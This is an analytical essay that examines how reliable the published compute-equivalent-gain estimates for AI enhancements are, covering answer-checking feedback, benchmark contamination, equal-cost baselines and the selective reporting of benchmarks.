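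The 15-point slope comes from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a study of fine-tuning for agents. *FireAct* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 HotpotQA questions with three kinds of prompt and Google as the search tool. The LATS experiments used 100 questions and a Wikipedia search. The last column below shows the CEG that each slope would give for the 39-point gain.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference | CEG |
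|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 22.4 | 37.2 | 14.8 | 430 |
| Chain of thought | 28.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 | 200 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 42.0 | 10.6 | 4,800 |

Davidson and colleagues used the first row. Their baseline was ReAct, so the third row would have been the closer match, and it gives a CEG more than ten times as high. The guess about training compute matters nearly as much. If GPT-4 had 5 times GPT-3.5's compute instead of 10, the survey's calculation would give 66, and with 20 times it would give about 2,400. One reasonable change can put the result anywhere from 66 to 4,800, which is too wide a range for a useful estimate.

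Reflexion's HotpotQA figure is easier to check. Lifland and colleagues calculated a CEG of about 86 from a 29-point gain, which seems to compare a Reflexion score from the LATS paper with a baseline from Chen and colleagues. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same 100 questions. Reflexion raised GPT-3.5 from 26% to 38%, and GPT-4 scored 39% without it. The gain is 12 points and the slope is 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the CEG is 10^(12/13), or about 8. This estimate still depends on the guessed compute ratio, but taking all the scores from one set of experiments makes it about ten times smaller.

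### Feedback on whether the answer was right

On HotpotQA, the LATS and Reflexion scaffolds received feedback that the plain model did not. Whenever the agent submits an answer, the test environment checks it against the correct one and reports the result, which Zhou and colleagues call an "oracle setup." LATS stops if the answer is right and otherwise keeps searching, for up to 50 attempts. Reflexion gets the same feedback between attempts and stops trying a question after three failures in a row.

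The signal changes what the score measures. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts if it is stopped when it reaches the right answer. Some HotpotQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so learning that one answer is wrong reveals the right one.

Real models show the same effect on HumanEval. Lifland and colleagues report that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI programming model from 2022, solved 47% of the problems on its first attempt and 92% within 100 attempts. This older model could therefore roughly match GPT-4 with LATS without a scaffold, if something could identify the correct program among the 100 attempts.

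However, retrying doesn't explain all of LATS's gain on HotpotQA. ReAct scored only 38% when Zhou and colleagues gave it 50 attempts. LATS's score fell from 63% to 37% when they removed the model's own scoring of partial attempts, even though LATS still had the correctness signal. The search seems to use that signal well. But all of these scores come from the oracle setup, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain would remain without the signal.

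#### Self-correction without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction with and without information about whether the answer was correct. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, they stopped as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model decided whether to change its answer. They used complete test sets for GPT-3.5, and 100 or 200 questions per test for GPT-4. The table gives the percentage correct. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

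| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, with the signal | Corrected, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the signal and fell without it. Without it, the models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones, which the signal prevents. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA is partly due to the prompt, since asking a model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another plausible option. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. Some lowered scores less, but none improved on the first answers.

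These results are for models from 2023, and later models are better at noticing errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and let it continue. Every model recovered at least some of the time, although all except DeepSeek's R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. An agent built on a current model may therefore need the signal less than GPT-3.5 did. That doesn't make the HotpotQA multipliers more reliable, because they came from GPT-3.5 with the signal.

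#### Programs can be tested

This problem is smaller in the HumanEval results. Shinn and colleagues had the model write up to six tests of its own for each problem, and Zhou and colleagues had it write four. Kapoor and colleagues say that both agents used the example tests supplied with the problem, which conflicts with the original papers. On either account, neither agent saw the hidden tests that determine its score. Both agents could run their code, which gave them information the plain model lacked, but any programmer could give a model the same help.

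How much this helps depends on the quality of the tests. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%, but lowered its score on MBPP, another set of Python problems, from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to wrong programs that passed the model's own tests. These made up 1.4% of passing programs on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

They also removed parts of Reflexion on 50 hard problems translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. With written reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, less than the plain model, because it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no written reflections, it solved 60%. Both parts therefore seem to matter, although 8 points is only four problems.

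### Comparisons at equal cost

Researchers can test whether a method adds anything beyond extra attempts by giving the plain model the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues did this for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. They compared debate with a majority vote, using GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K.

| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
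|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (no vote) | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate scores about 6 points higher than a single answer but about 5 points lower than a vote over nine answers. Its CEG would therefore be above 1 when measured against the single answer and below 1 when measured against the vote.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) extends this kind of comparison to seven reasoning strategies and counts both model calls and tokens. Many of the strategies rely on a model to judge its own answers. The study concludes that self-evaluation could improve results with little compute, but that the models of the time were mostly incapable of it.

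Kapoor and colleagues compared coding agents on HumanEval by their cost in dollars. They reran LATS, Reflexion and a debugging agent called LDB, along with three simple baselines:

- **Retry** calls the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature a little each time, so that later attempts differ more.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

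The baselines could run the example tests, so they had roughly the same information as the agents. Warming with GPT-4 was about as accurate as the best agent, and the difference was not significant. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The table shows three of the results.

| System | Score | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |
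| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

With GPT-4, LATS cost 34 times as much as Reflexion and scored 0.2 points higher, which is less than one problem.

The results also undermine the comparison behind the survey's CEG for LATS. If LATS with GPT-4 cost over 50 times as much as warming, then warming cost less than $2.70. Since warming begins with an ordinary GPT-4 attempt, a single attempt can't have cost more than that. GPT-3.5 with LATS therefore cost at least three times as much as the plain GPT-4 it was supposed to replace. (Prices reflect more than compute, but OpenAI was hardly likely to be charging less for its stronger model.)

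Kapoor and colleagues say it is still an open question whether planning and reflection help with programming, and that these methods may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench, where an agent fixes problems in real software. Plain GPT-4 already solves 80% or more of HumanEval, which leaves little room for a better method to show an advantage.

They also found that many of the agent scores developers reported were higher than the best of five reruns, and that some reported baselines were lower than the worst of five. The reinforcement-learning papers show a similar pattern.

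### Is turning compute into accuracy an advance?

Lifland and colleagues partly defend compute-heavy methods. They argue that a technique that efficiently turns extra compute into better performance has value, because an older technique might have gained little from the same compute. On this view, the extra calls are part of the technique, and a plain model with one attempt is a fair baseline.

LATS on HotpotQA fits this defence fairly well. It considers five options in each of 50 rounds, so Zhou and colleagues also gave ReAct 250 attempts. ReAct reached 42% and LATS 63%. With the survey's slope of 15 points, this 21-point difference gives a CEG of about 25. That is far below 400, but it suggests that LATS used its attempts much better than simple repetition did. The figure still somewhat favours LATS, because LATS makes further calls to score its options and write reflections.

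The defence fails on HumanEval, where calling GPT-4 again after a failed test scores as high as LATS for about a fiftieth of the cost. It also fails for debate on GSM8K, where majority voting is more accurate with the same number of answers.

How much inference cost matters also depends on how the multiplier will be used. A company that answers millions of questions has to pay for every extra call. Davidson and colleagues point out that the cost for a single user is tiny compared with the cost of pre-training, so a person who wants one dangerous result could easily afford 168 calls. A regulator setting a safety buffer should therefore count gains from expensive methods, even if those gains would disappear in an equal-cost comparison.

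The regulator should be stricter about extra information than about extra inference compute. Someone writing malicious software can run it and see whether it works, so the HumanEval results are relevant to that threat. The HotpotQA results, however, required an environment that already contained the correct answers.

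## Had the models already seen the test questions?

In the HotpotQA experiments, the scaffolds learned during the test whether an answer was right. A model can also pick up answers before the test begins. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, answers or near copies in a model's training data, and it lets a model answer from memory a question that was meant to test its ability. Test material can influence a score in several ways:

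- **Pre-training.** Developers collect text from the web, and the web contains benchmarks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to public code repositories that store benchmark problems alongside their official solutions.
- **Fine-tuning.** The extra training data for a mathematics or coding model may include reworded test problems, or solutions written by another model that had memorised them.
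- **Retrieval.** A model that looks up text can find the test document in its database while it takes the test, even if it never trained on it.
- **Practice.** Developers can train a model on the type and format of the test without using any test question. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, but it can distort a comparison in much the same way.

### Which way the error runs

The effect of a leak on a CEG depends on which model's score it raises. Every row of the table uses the invented model's measured scores: 40 for the plain model, 55 with ten times the compute and 52 with the enhancement, which give a CEG of 6.3. The rows differ in which of these scores include five points from leaked questions.

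| Models with five leaked points | Scores without the leak (plain, 10× compute, enhanced) | CEG without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 55, 52 | 6.3 |
| Enhanced model only | 40, 55, 47 | 2.9 |
| Larger plain model only | 40, 50, 52 | 16 |
| All three | 35, 50, 47 | 6.3 |

If test questions leak to the enhanced model, the published CEG is more than twice what it should be. The same leak to the larger plain model makes it less than half what it should be. Prompting techniques are less prone to the overestimate, because the plain and enhanced models have the same training data. But fine-tuning and retrieval give the enhanced model text that the plain one may lack.

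### The retrieval figure of 43

The survey's CEG of 43 is for RETRO, a retrieval model. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) tested it at several sizes in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar passages and uses them, along with the text that followed them, to predict the next chunk. If the database holds a copy of the test document, the text that followed is the same text RETRO has to predict.

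The figure of 43 comes from Wikitext103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles. Borgeaud and colleagues removed its test articles from their Wikipedia data, along with any training document that closely matched a test document. But other websites copy Wikipedia, and the filter missed some copies. For example, the model retrieved the second and third chunks of the article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe almost word for word from another web page.

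In a separate experiment, Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to a model trained on Wikitext103 and varied the database it retrieved from. The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) on the validation articles.

| Database | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.5 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.5 |
| 1% of the full collection | 18 billion | 18.9 |
| 10% of the full collection | 179 billion | 13.5 |
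| Full collection | 1.8 trillion | 3.2 |

A perplexity of 3.2 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Models don't predict unfamiliar prose that well, and Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the result partly to copies their filter missed. On a logarithmic scale, retrieval from Wikipedia provided about 8% of the total improvement. The other 92% came from the rest of the collection, though some of that gain probably came from useful text rather than copies.

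#### What remains without the copies

Borgeaud and colleagues also measured the overlap directly. For each test chunk, they found the ten most similar passages in the training data and the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They then recalculated each model's loss, a measure of prediction error, using only chunks whose longest shared run was short enough.

On both Wikitext103 and C4, the collection of web text, RETRO and the plain models did better on chunks with more overlap, and RETRO benefited more. RETRO still beat the plain models on chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved passages. Borgeaud and colleagues conclude that leakage explains only a modest fraction of RETRO's gains.

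That may be true of their datasets as a group, but the perplexities above make it hard to believe of Wikitext103. The overlap analysis supports a CEG above 1 on clean text, but not a CEG of 43, because Borgeaud and colleagues don't convert the filtered losses into an equivalent model size.

The Wikipedia row allows a very rough estimate of the CEG without the copies. Retrieval from Wikipedia reduced the loss by about 5%, and on C4 a plain model 2.5 times larger had about 6% less loss. If size helps about as much on Wikitext103, the CEG would be around 2.

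The survey's figures for C4, 8 and 17, are lower, but they also depend heavily on the database. Borgeaud and colleagues report RETRO's loss on C4 for databases of different sizes. Comparing the 172-million-parameter version with plain models, and interpolating between their sizes, gives these CEGs:

| Tokens in the database | Loss (bits per byte) | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.98 | 1 |
| 4 billion | 0.97 | 1.2 |
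| 180 billion | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| 360 billion | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 900 billion | 0.88 | 4.6 |
| Full database, 1.75 trillion | 0.82 | 15 |

The CEG of 15 is consistent with the survey's estimate of at least 8. Removing about half the database cuts the CEG from 15 to below 5. We would expect such a drop if much of the gain came from finding particular passages, but those passages could be either helpful sources or copies of the test material.

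RETRO gained almost nothing on the survey's other two datasets, Curation Corpus and LAMBADA. This doesn't prove that the gains elsewhere came from leakage, because the Curation Corpus task is to summarize an article the model is given, so there is little to look up.

Better evidence comes from Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited in September 2021, after Borgeaud and colleagues had built the database. RETRO beat plain models of every size on these articles. In one article, it used older news reports to predict the original dates of the Tokyo Paralympics. So retrieval helps with new text, but the gain is smaller than on Wikitext103.

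#### Copying is not always cheating

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues are more sceptical in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023). They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter RETRO with a much smaller dataset and measured its loss with retrieval on and off. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, 42% on code and 3% on Wikipedia.

They then looked at individual tokens and found that nearly all of the improvement came from tokens that appeared in the retrieved passages, even when the shared run was short. For other tokens, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance. This weakens the original argument that a gain on chunks with up to eight shared tokens reflects more than copying. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) similarly found that RETRO's gains track shared tokens more closely than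 similarity of meaning.

However, copying a football team's name from an older article about the same player is a legitimate use of retrieval. A count of shared tokens includes such copying along with leaked test text, so Norlund and colleagues haven't shown that all of the gain is contamination. Their database also had only about 2.5% as many tokens as the original. Overlap counts can also miss leaked text, because a reworded copy of a test passage may share no long run of tokens with it.

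### Qwen models that can finish the question

Borgeaud and colleagues could search their own database, but outsiders usually can't search a company's training data and have to infer contamination from the model's output.

Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of mathematics problems and had them continue the text. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. LiveMathBench, used here in its May 2025 version, is a collection of recent problems. OCWCourses is the set of university problems from the Minerva paper.

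| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME'24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME'25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OCWCourses | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

AIME'24 and AIME'25 have the same format, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 between them. Skill at mathematics can't explain why the model can fill in missing words from the 2024 problems but none from the 2025 problems.

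Qwen2.5-Math also often produced the correct answer when given only part of a problem. It answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given 60% of each problem, compared with 72.2% when given the complete problems. Llama answered 2.4% of the shortened problems correctly. On AIME'24, Qwen2.5-Math answered four of the 30 problems correctly whether it was given the whole text or only the first 40%.

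This method needs a control, because a model can sometimes guess a short ending. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each problem, Llama completed 10% of the AIME'25 problems exactly, although it was released before that competition. The results with 60% shown are more convincing, because the rate of exact completions on new problems falls to zero.

The method can also miss contamination. Qwen3, the next generation, shows the same pattern, and its 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems. The finished chat version completed only 7.4%, presumably because further training had made it less likely to continue the text, not because it had erased the memorized problems. A low completion rate therefore doesn't show that a chat model is uncontaminated, and no completion test can detect a problem that appeared in the training data only in different words.

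Recall also grew with model size. The Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems. If larger models answer more questions from memory, contamination makes the scaling curve steeper, which lowers the CEG of any enhancement measured against it, as in the third row of the invented example. A contaminated benchmark therefore doesn't always make an enhancement look better.

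### Reinforcement learning on problems nobody had seen

Wu and colleagues then asked whether memorization explains why reinforcement learning raises Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards are random. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers and operations. No model could have seen these problems before, and the researchers could set the difficulty.

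They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on 700 five-step problems and tested it on another 300, and did the same with ten-step problems. The answers often had long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been positive. Instead, the reward r depended on the distance between the model's answer a and the correct answer b:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

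Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An exact answer earns 1, and the reward falls as the absolute and relative errors grow.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or incorrect rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. So reinforcement learning with correct rewards can produce a real gain on clean problems, at least for this model and this kind of arithmetic.

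Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination causes the gains from random rewards on MATH-500, and that their results rule out Qwen's general strength in mathematics as the explanation. The experiment seems too indirect to support these conclusions. Besides being new to the model, the random arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 because they include no word problems or geometry, and because the reward gives partial credit.

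Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation in *Mirage or Method?*, which tested on different models and tasks several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that rewards needn't be accurate. Many of the effects appeared only when the model could already do the task well, as measured by whether at least one of several attempts was correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning also worked on harder tasks.

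A model can do well on a benchmark through memorisation or skill. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. The claim that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards is plausible but unproven.

### Newly written tests

Another way to check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether models score lower on them. In 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compared models' scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set written to resemble it. The table shows some of the models that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K.

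| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math, 7 billion | 52.9 | 42.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM, 67 billion | 61.5 | 52.2 | 9.3 |
| Phi-2 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 49.9 | 44.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 53.8 | 51.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder, 33 billion | 41.9 | 40.9 | 1.0 |

Drops of about 6 points were typical in this range. The study found clear signs of overfitting in some model families, including Mistral and Phi, but few or none in others.

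Two rows of the table show how this can affect a CEG. Xwin-Math is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics. On GSM8K, the version with 7 billion parameters scores within a point of plain Llama 2 with 70 billion, so the fine-tuning appears to be worth nearly ten times the training compute. On the new problems, it scores almost 9 points lower than the larger model. If plain Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 15% on both tests, the CEG would fall from about 9.5 on GSM8K to 5.7 on the new problems. The fine-tuning still helps a lot, but less than the GSM8K results suggest.

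A model's score may fall on GSM1k because the model memorised test problems from GSM8K, because its developers tuned it too closely to the style of GSM8K, or because the new problems are slightly harder. Harder problems would lower every model's score, so the differences between models are more informative than any single drop. GSM1k provides good evidence that some GSM8K scores were too high, but memorisation is only one possible reason.

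### Practising for the test

New questions in the old format can't show whether a model has practiced that format. A model trained on thousands of school word problems may do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k because it has learned a skill that applies to both. Its scores reflect real skill, but comparing them with those of a plain model without such practice may still be misleading.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that newer base models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. When they fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data before testing, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. The apparent progress seems to have come mostly from newer models having already trained on more of this kind of data, rather than from a more efficient use of compute.

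This matters for any CEG that compares a fine-tuned model with plain ones. If a little practice would raise the plain models' scores but not the fine-tuned model's, the CEG is too high, just as it is when the plain models are badly tested.

Whether to correct for this depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a better mathematics tutor can count the practice as part of the enhancement. To test whether the technique adds anything beyond familiarity with the task, an evaluator should first give both models the same practice through fine-tuning. This removes differences in preparation but not the effect of leaked questions, because a model can retain memorised answers after the extra fine-tuning.

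### What this means for the survey's largest figures

These studies establish contamination for only one figure in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, retrieval on Wikitext103, where Borgeaud and colleagues found the copied passages. Contamination is only suspected for the survey's other figures, more strongly for some than for others.

Minerva deserves the most attention because its CEGs are so large and its fine-tuning data included mathematical text that wasn't in PaLM's training data. Qwen can recite MATH problems, so their text was available to at least one developer who collected data from the web. Minerva's developers may have collected some of it too, though we can't tell from Qwen whether they did. The Qwen models could complete almost none of the problems in OCWCourses, the other benchmark behind the bound of 67. Copies of those problems were probably much rarer online, so leaked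 questions are a less likely explanation for Minerva's lead on that benchmark.

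## Were the tasks chosen because the method did well on them?

A CEG can be unrepresentative even when no test questions have leaked, because someone decided which tests to run and which results to report. Selection can happen at three points:

- **Benchmarks.** Developers test a technique on tasks that suit it.
- **Comparisons.** Developers include larger plain models mainly when the enhanced model beats them.
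- **Results.** In their survey, Davidson and colleagues usually keep the highest CEG on each benchmark and then choose which benchmarks to report.

None of this requires dishonesty. Anyone who gives a model a calculator will naturally test it on arithmetic.

### Ten tests of the same small gain

Suppose that on every benchmark, an enhancement adds 6 points and ten times as much training compute adds 15. The true CEG is then 10^(6/15), or about 2.5. The developers test the enhancement on ten benchmarks of 200 questions each, so each measured gain has a standard error of about 5 points. The table shows the average outcome, from the luckiest benchmark to the unluckiest.

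| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 13.7 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | −1.7 |
| CEG | 8.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A survey that reports only the highest of the ten results gives 8.2, more than three times the true value. The median of all ten is 2.5, which is correct. But if the developers publish only their best four results, the median of those is about 4.8, so even a careful survey can't fully correct for selection before publication.

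Choosing which comparisons to report has a similar effect. A plain model with five times the compute would score 10.5 points higher, and the enhanced model beats that gain on only two of the ten benchmarks. If the developers report the larger model's scores on only those two, readers see a CEG of "over 5" both times and don't see the comparisons that would contradict it.

In this example all the variation is luck, so a second test on the top benchmark would probably give a value near 2.5. Real techniques also help some tasks more than others. If that caused the high value, a second test would give a high value again, but it would still be a poor guide to the gain on other tasks.

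### Toolformer's tests

The survey's CEGs for Toolformer range from 1 on translation to over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates. *Toolformer* (2023) states that it used tasks "where we assume at least one of the considered tools to be useful". This choice is reasonable for the paper's own question, whether a model can learn when to call a tool. The developers also blocked some tools that would have made a test too easy, such as Wikipedia search on questions taken from Wikipedia.

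The table shows some of the scores. Toolformer is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training the 66-billion-parameter OPT took about 7 times as much compute as training GPT-J, and that training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer | OPT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (mathematics) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
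| Dateset (dates) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |
| MLQA, questions in Spanish | 15.2 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| MLQA, questions in German | 16.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The developers wrote Dateset themselves to test the calendar tool. One example question is which day of the week it was 30 days ago, which nobody can answer without today's date. More pre-training can't supply the date, and GPT-3 does worse than the much smaller GPT-J. An enhancement with no effect would therefore have a CEG of "over 20" on this test, as happened with TruthfulQA.

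The "over 7" for question answering comes from beating OPT, but plain GPT-J already beats OPT on Natural Questions. GPT-3 is a better comparison because it improves on GPT-J. A straight line between GPT-J and GPT-3 gives CEGs of about 4.5 on Natural Questions, 2 on TriviaQA and 9 on a third dataset, Web Questions.

On MLQA, a test with an English paragraph and a question in another language, Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of six languages. The survey's lower-bound method would give "over 20" for each of the five. Davidson and colleagues sensibly ignored those comparisons. GPT-3 scored badly mostly because it didn't answer in English, and Toolformer was on average no better than GPT-J. The range from 1 to 20 therefore partly reflects a change in the comparison, because they compared Toolformer with a larger model on dates and with a model of the same size on translation.

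### Similar gains, very different multipliers

The scores that Lewkowycz and colleagues report for the smallest version of Minerva don't show that fine-tuning on mathematical text helps far more on some tests than others, even though the fitted CEGs for Minerva range from 5 to 1,700.

| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning (8 billion parameters) | Gain from scaling PaLM from 8 to 540 billion | Survey's fitted CEG |
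|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.6 | 7.3 | 1,700 |
| OCWCourses | 6.2 | 5.6 | 67 |
| GSM8K | 12.1 | 52.4 | 5 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 13.6 | 36.7 | 5 |

Fine-tuning added about 12 points on both MATH and GSM8K, yet the CEGs differ by a factor of more than 300. Nearly all of that difference arises because the plain model barely improved with size on MATH but improved greatly on GSM8K. The largest gain from fine-tuning was on MMLU, which has one of the two lowest CEGs.

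Reporting the benchmark with the highest CEG therefore tends to favour tests on which extra compute helps least, so Davidson and colleagues caution that their highest figures may not hold on other datasets.

The next table uses the median instead of the highest value wherever the survey gives enough separate figures. For an even number of values, the median is the midpoint between the two middle values on a logarithmic scale.

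| Technique | CEGs by test or type of task | Highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 2, 2, 26 | 26 | 2 |
| Retrieval | 1, 1, 17, 43 | 43 | 4 |
| Minerva | 5, 5, 67, 1,700 | 1,700 | 18 |
| Minerva with voting | 6, 12, 2,400, 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 170 |
| Toolformer | 1, 7, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |

InstructGPT's median would probably be about 1, because the survey reports gains on four measures and little or no gain on "many" others. Few-shot prompting and retrieval also fall below 5, the level that the survey says most enhancements exceed. Toolformer's figure doesn't change, because a tool supplies most of the answer in three of its five types of task. Taking the median can't correct for the choice of tasks or for faults in the individual figures.

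### Where chain of thought helps

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best place to look for a wider sample of tasks, because so many researchers have used it. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for comparisons of chain of thought with direct answers. They found 110 suitable papers with 1,218 comparisons. In many of these papers, chain of thought was presumably only one of the methods tested, so the researchers had less reason to choose tasks that favoured it.

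The last column below converts the average gains into CEGs using the invented slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Real slopes vary, so only the differences between rows mean much.

| Type of task | Average gain (points) | Illustrative CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Logic | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. They also checked 182 combinations of model and dataset outside mathematics and formal logic, correcting strictly for the number of comparisons. Chain of thought improved results significantly in 59 of them, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder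 successor, MMLU Pro.

Even on MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The equals sign is a crude marker, because a model that writes out its working is more likely to use one. But the result is consistent with the survey's second estimate for MMLU, a low CEG of 1.2.

#### Why arithmetic benefits most

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from calculation to find out what the written steps contribute. They had models turn each GSM8K problem into a short Python program, then either answer straight away, work through the program step by step, or pass it to a computer to run. Having the program as a plan explained little of the gain. Working through it step by step helped much more, and running it was usually best.

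Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results, which a calculator or a Python program does better. Toolformer's calculator and chain of thought provide some of the same benefit, so multiplying their CEGs for mathematics would count that shared benefit twice.

#### Newer models

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and how much a prompt adds has changed since then. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the 198 questions in GPQA diamond, 25 times under each condition. For models without reasoning training, "think step by step" raised average scores by 4.4 to 13.5 points over an instruction to answer directly. However, most of these models write out some reasoning unless told not to, so telling them to answer directly makes the baseline artificially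 weak. The scores of three reasoning models changed by 2.9, 3.1 and −3.3 points.

For models trained to reason, it is more useful to compare the same model with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, on and with that mode off or at its minimum. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) made this comparison on two tests of factual knowledge. SimpleQA has short questions, and FRAMES has questions that require combining several facts.

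| Model | SimpleQA, off → on | FRAMES, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 14.6 → 64.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 22.0 → 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 16.9 → 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 50.4 → 52.8 |

Most of these gains are far above 0.7 points, so the finding that reasoning does little for factual questions doesn't hold for every newer model. But much of GPT-5's 50-point gain on FRAMES comes from answering more often. With minimal thinking, it answered 14.6% of the questions correctly and apparently only 10.4% incorrectly, so it seems to have declined the other 75%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer still improved clearly, from about 58% with minimal thinking to 81% with full thinking.

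Other recent tests also find that the benefit depends on both the task and the model:

- On one level of a spatial reasoning test, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered a small Qwen2.5 model by 15.6 points. On another level, most open models lost 14 to 27 points because they stopped giving answers in the required format.
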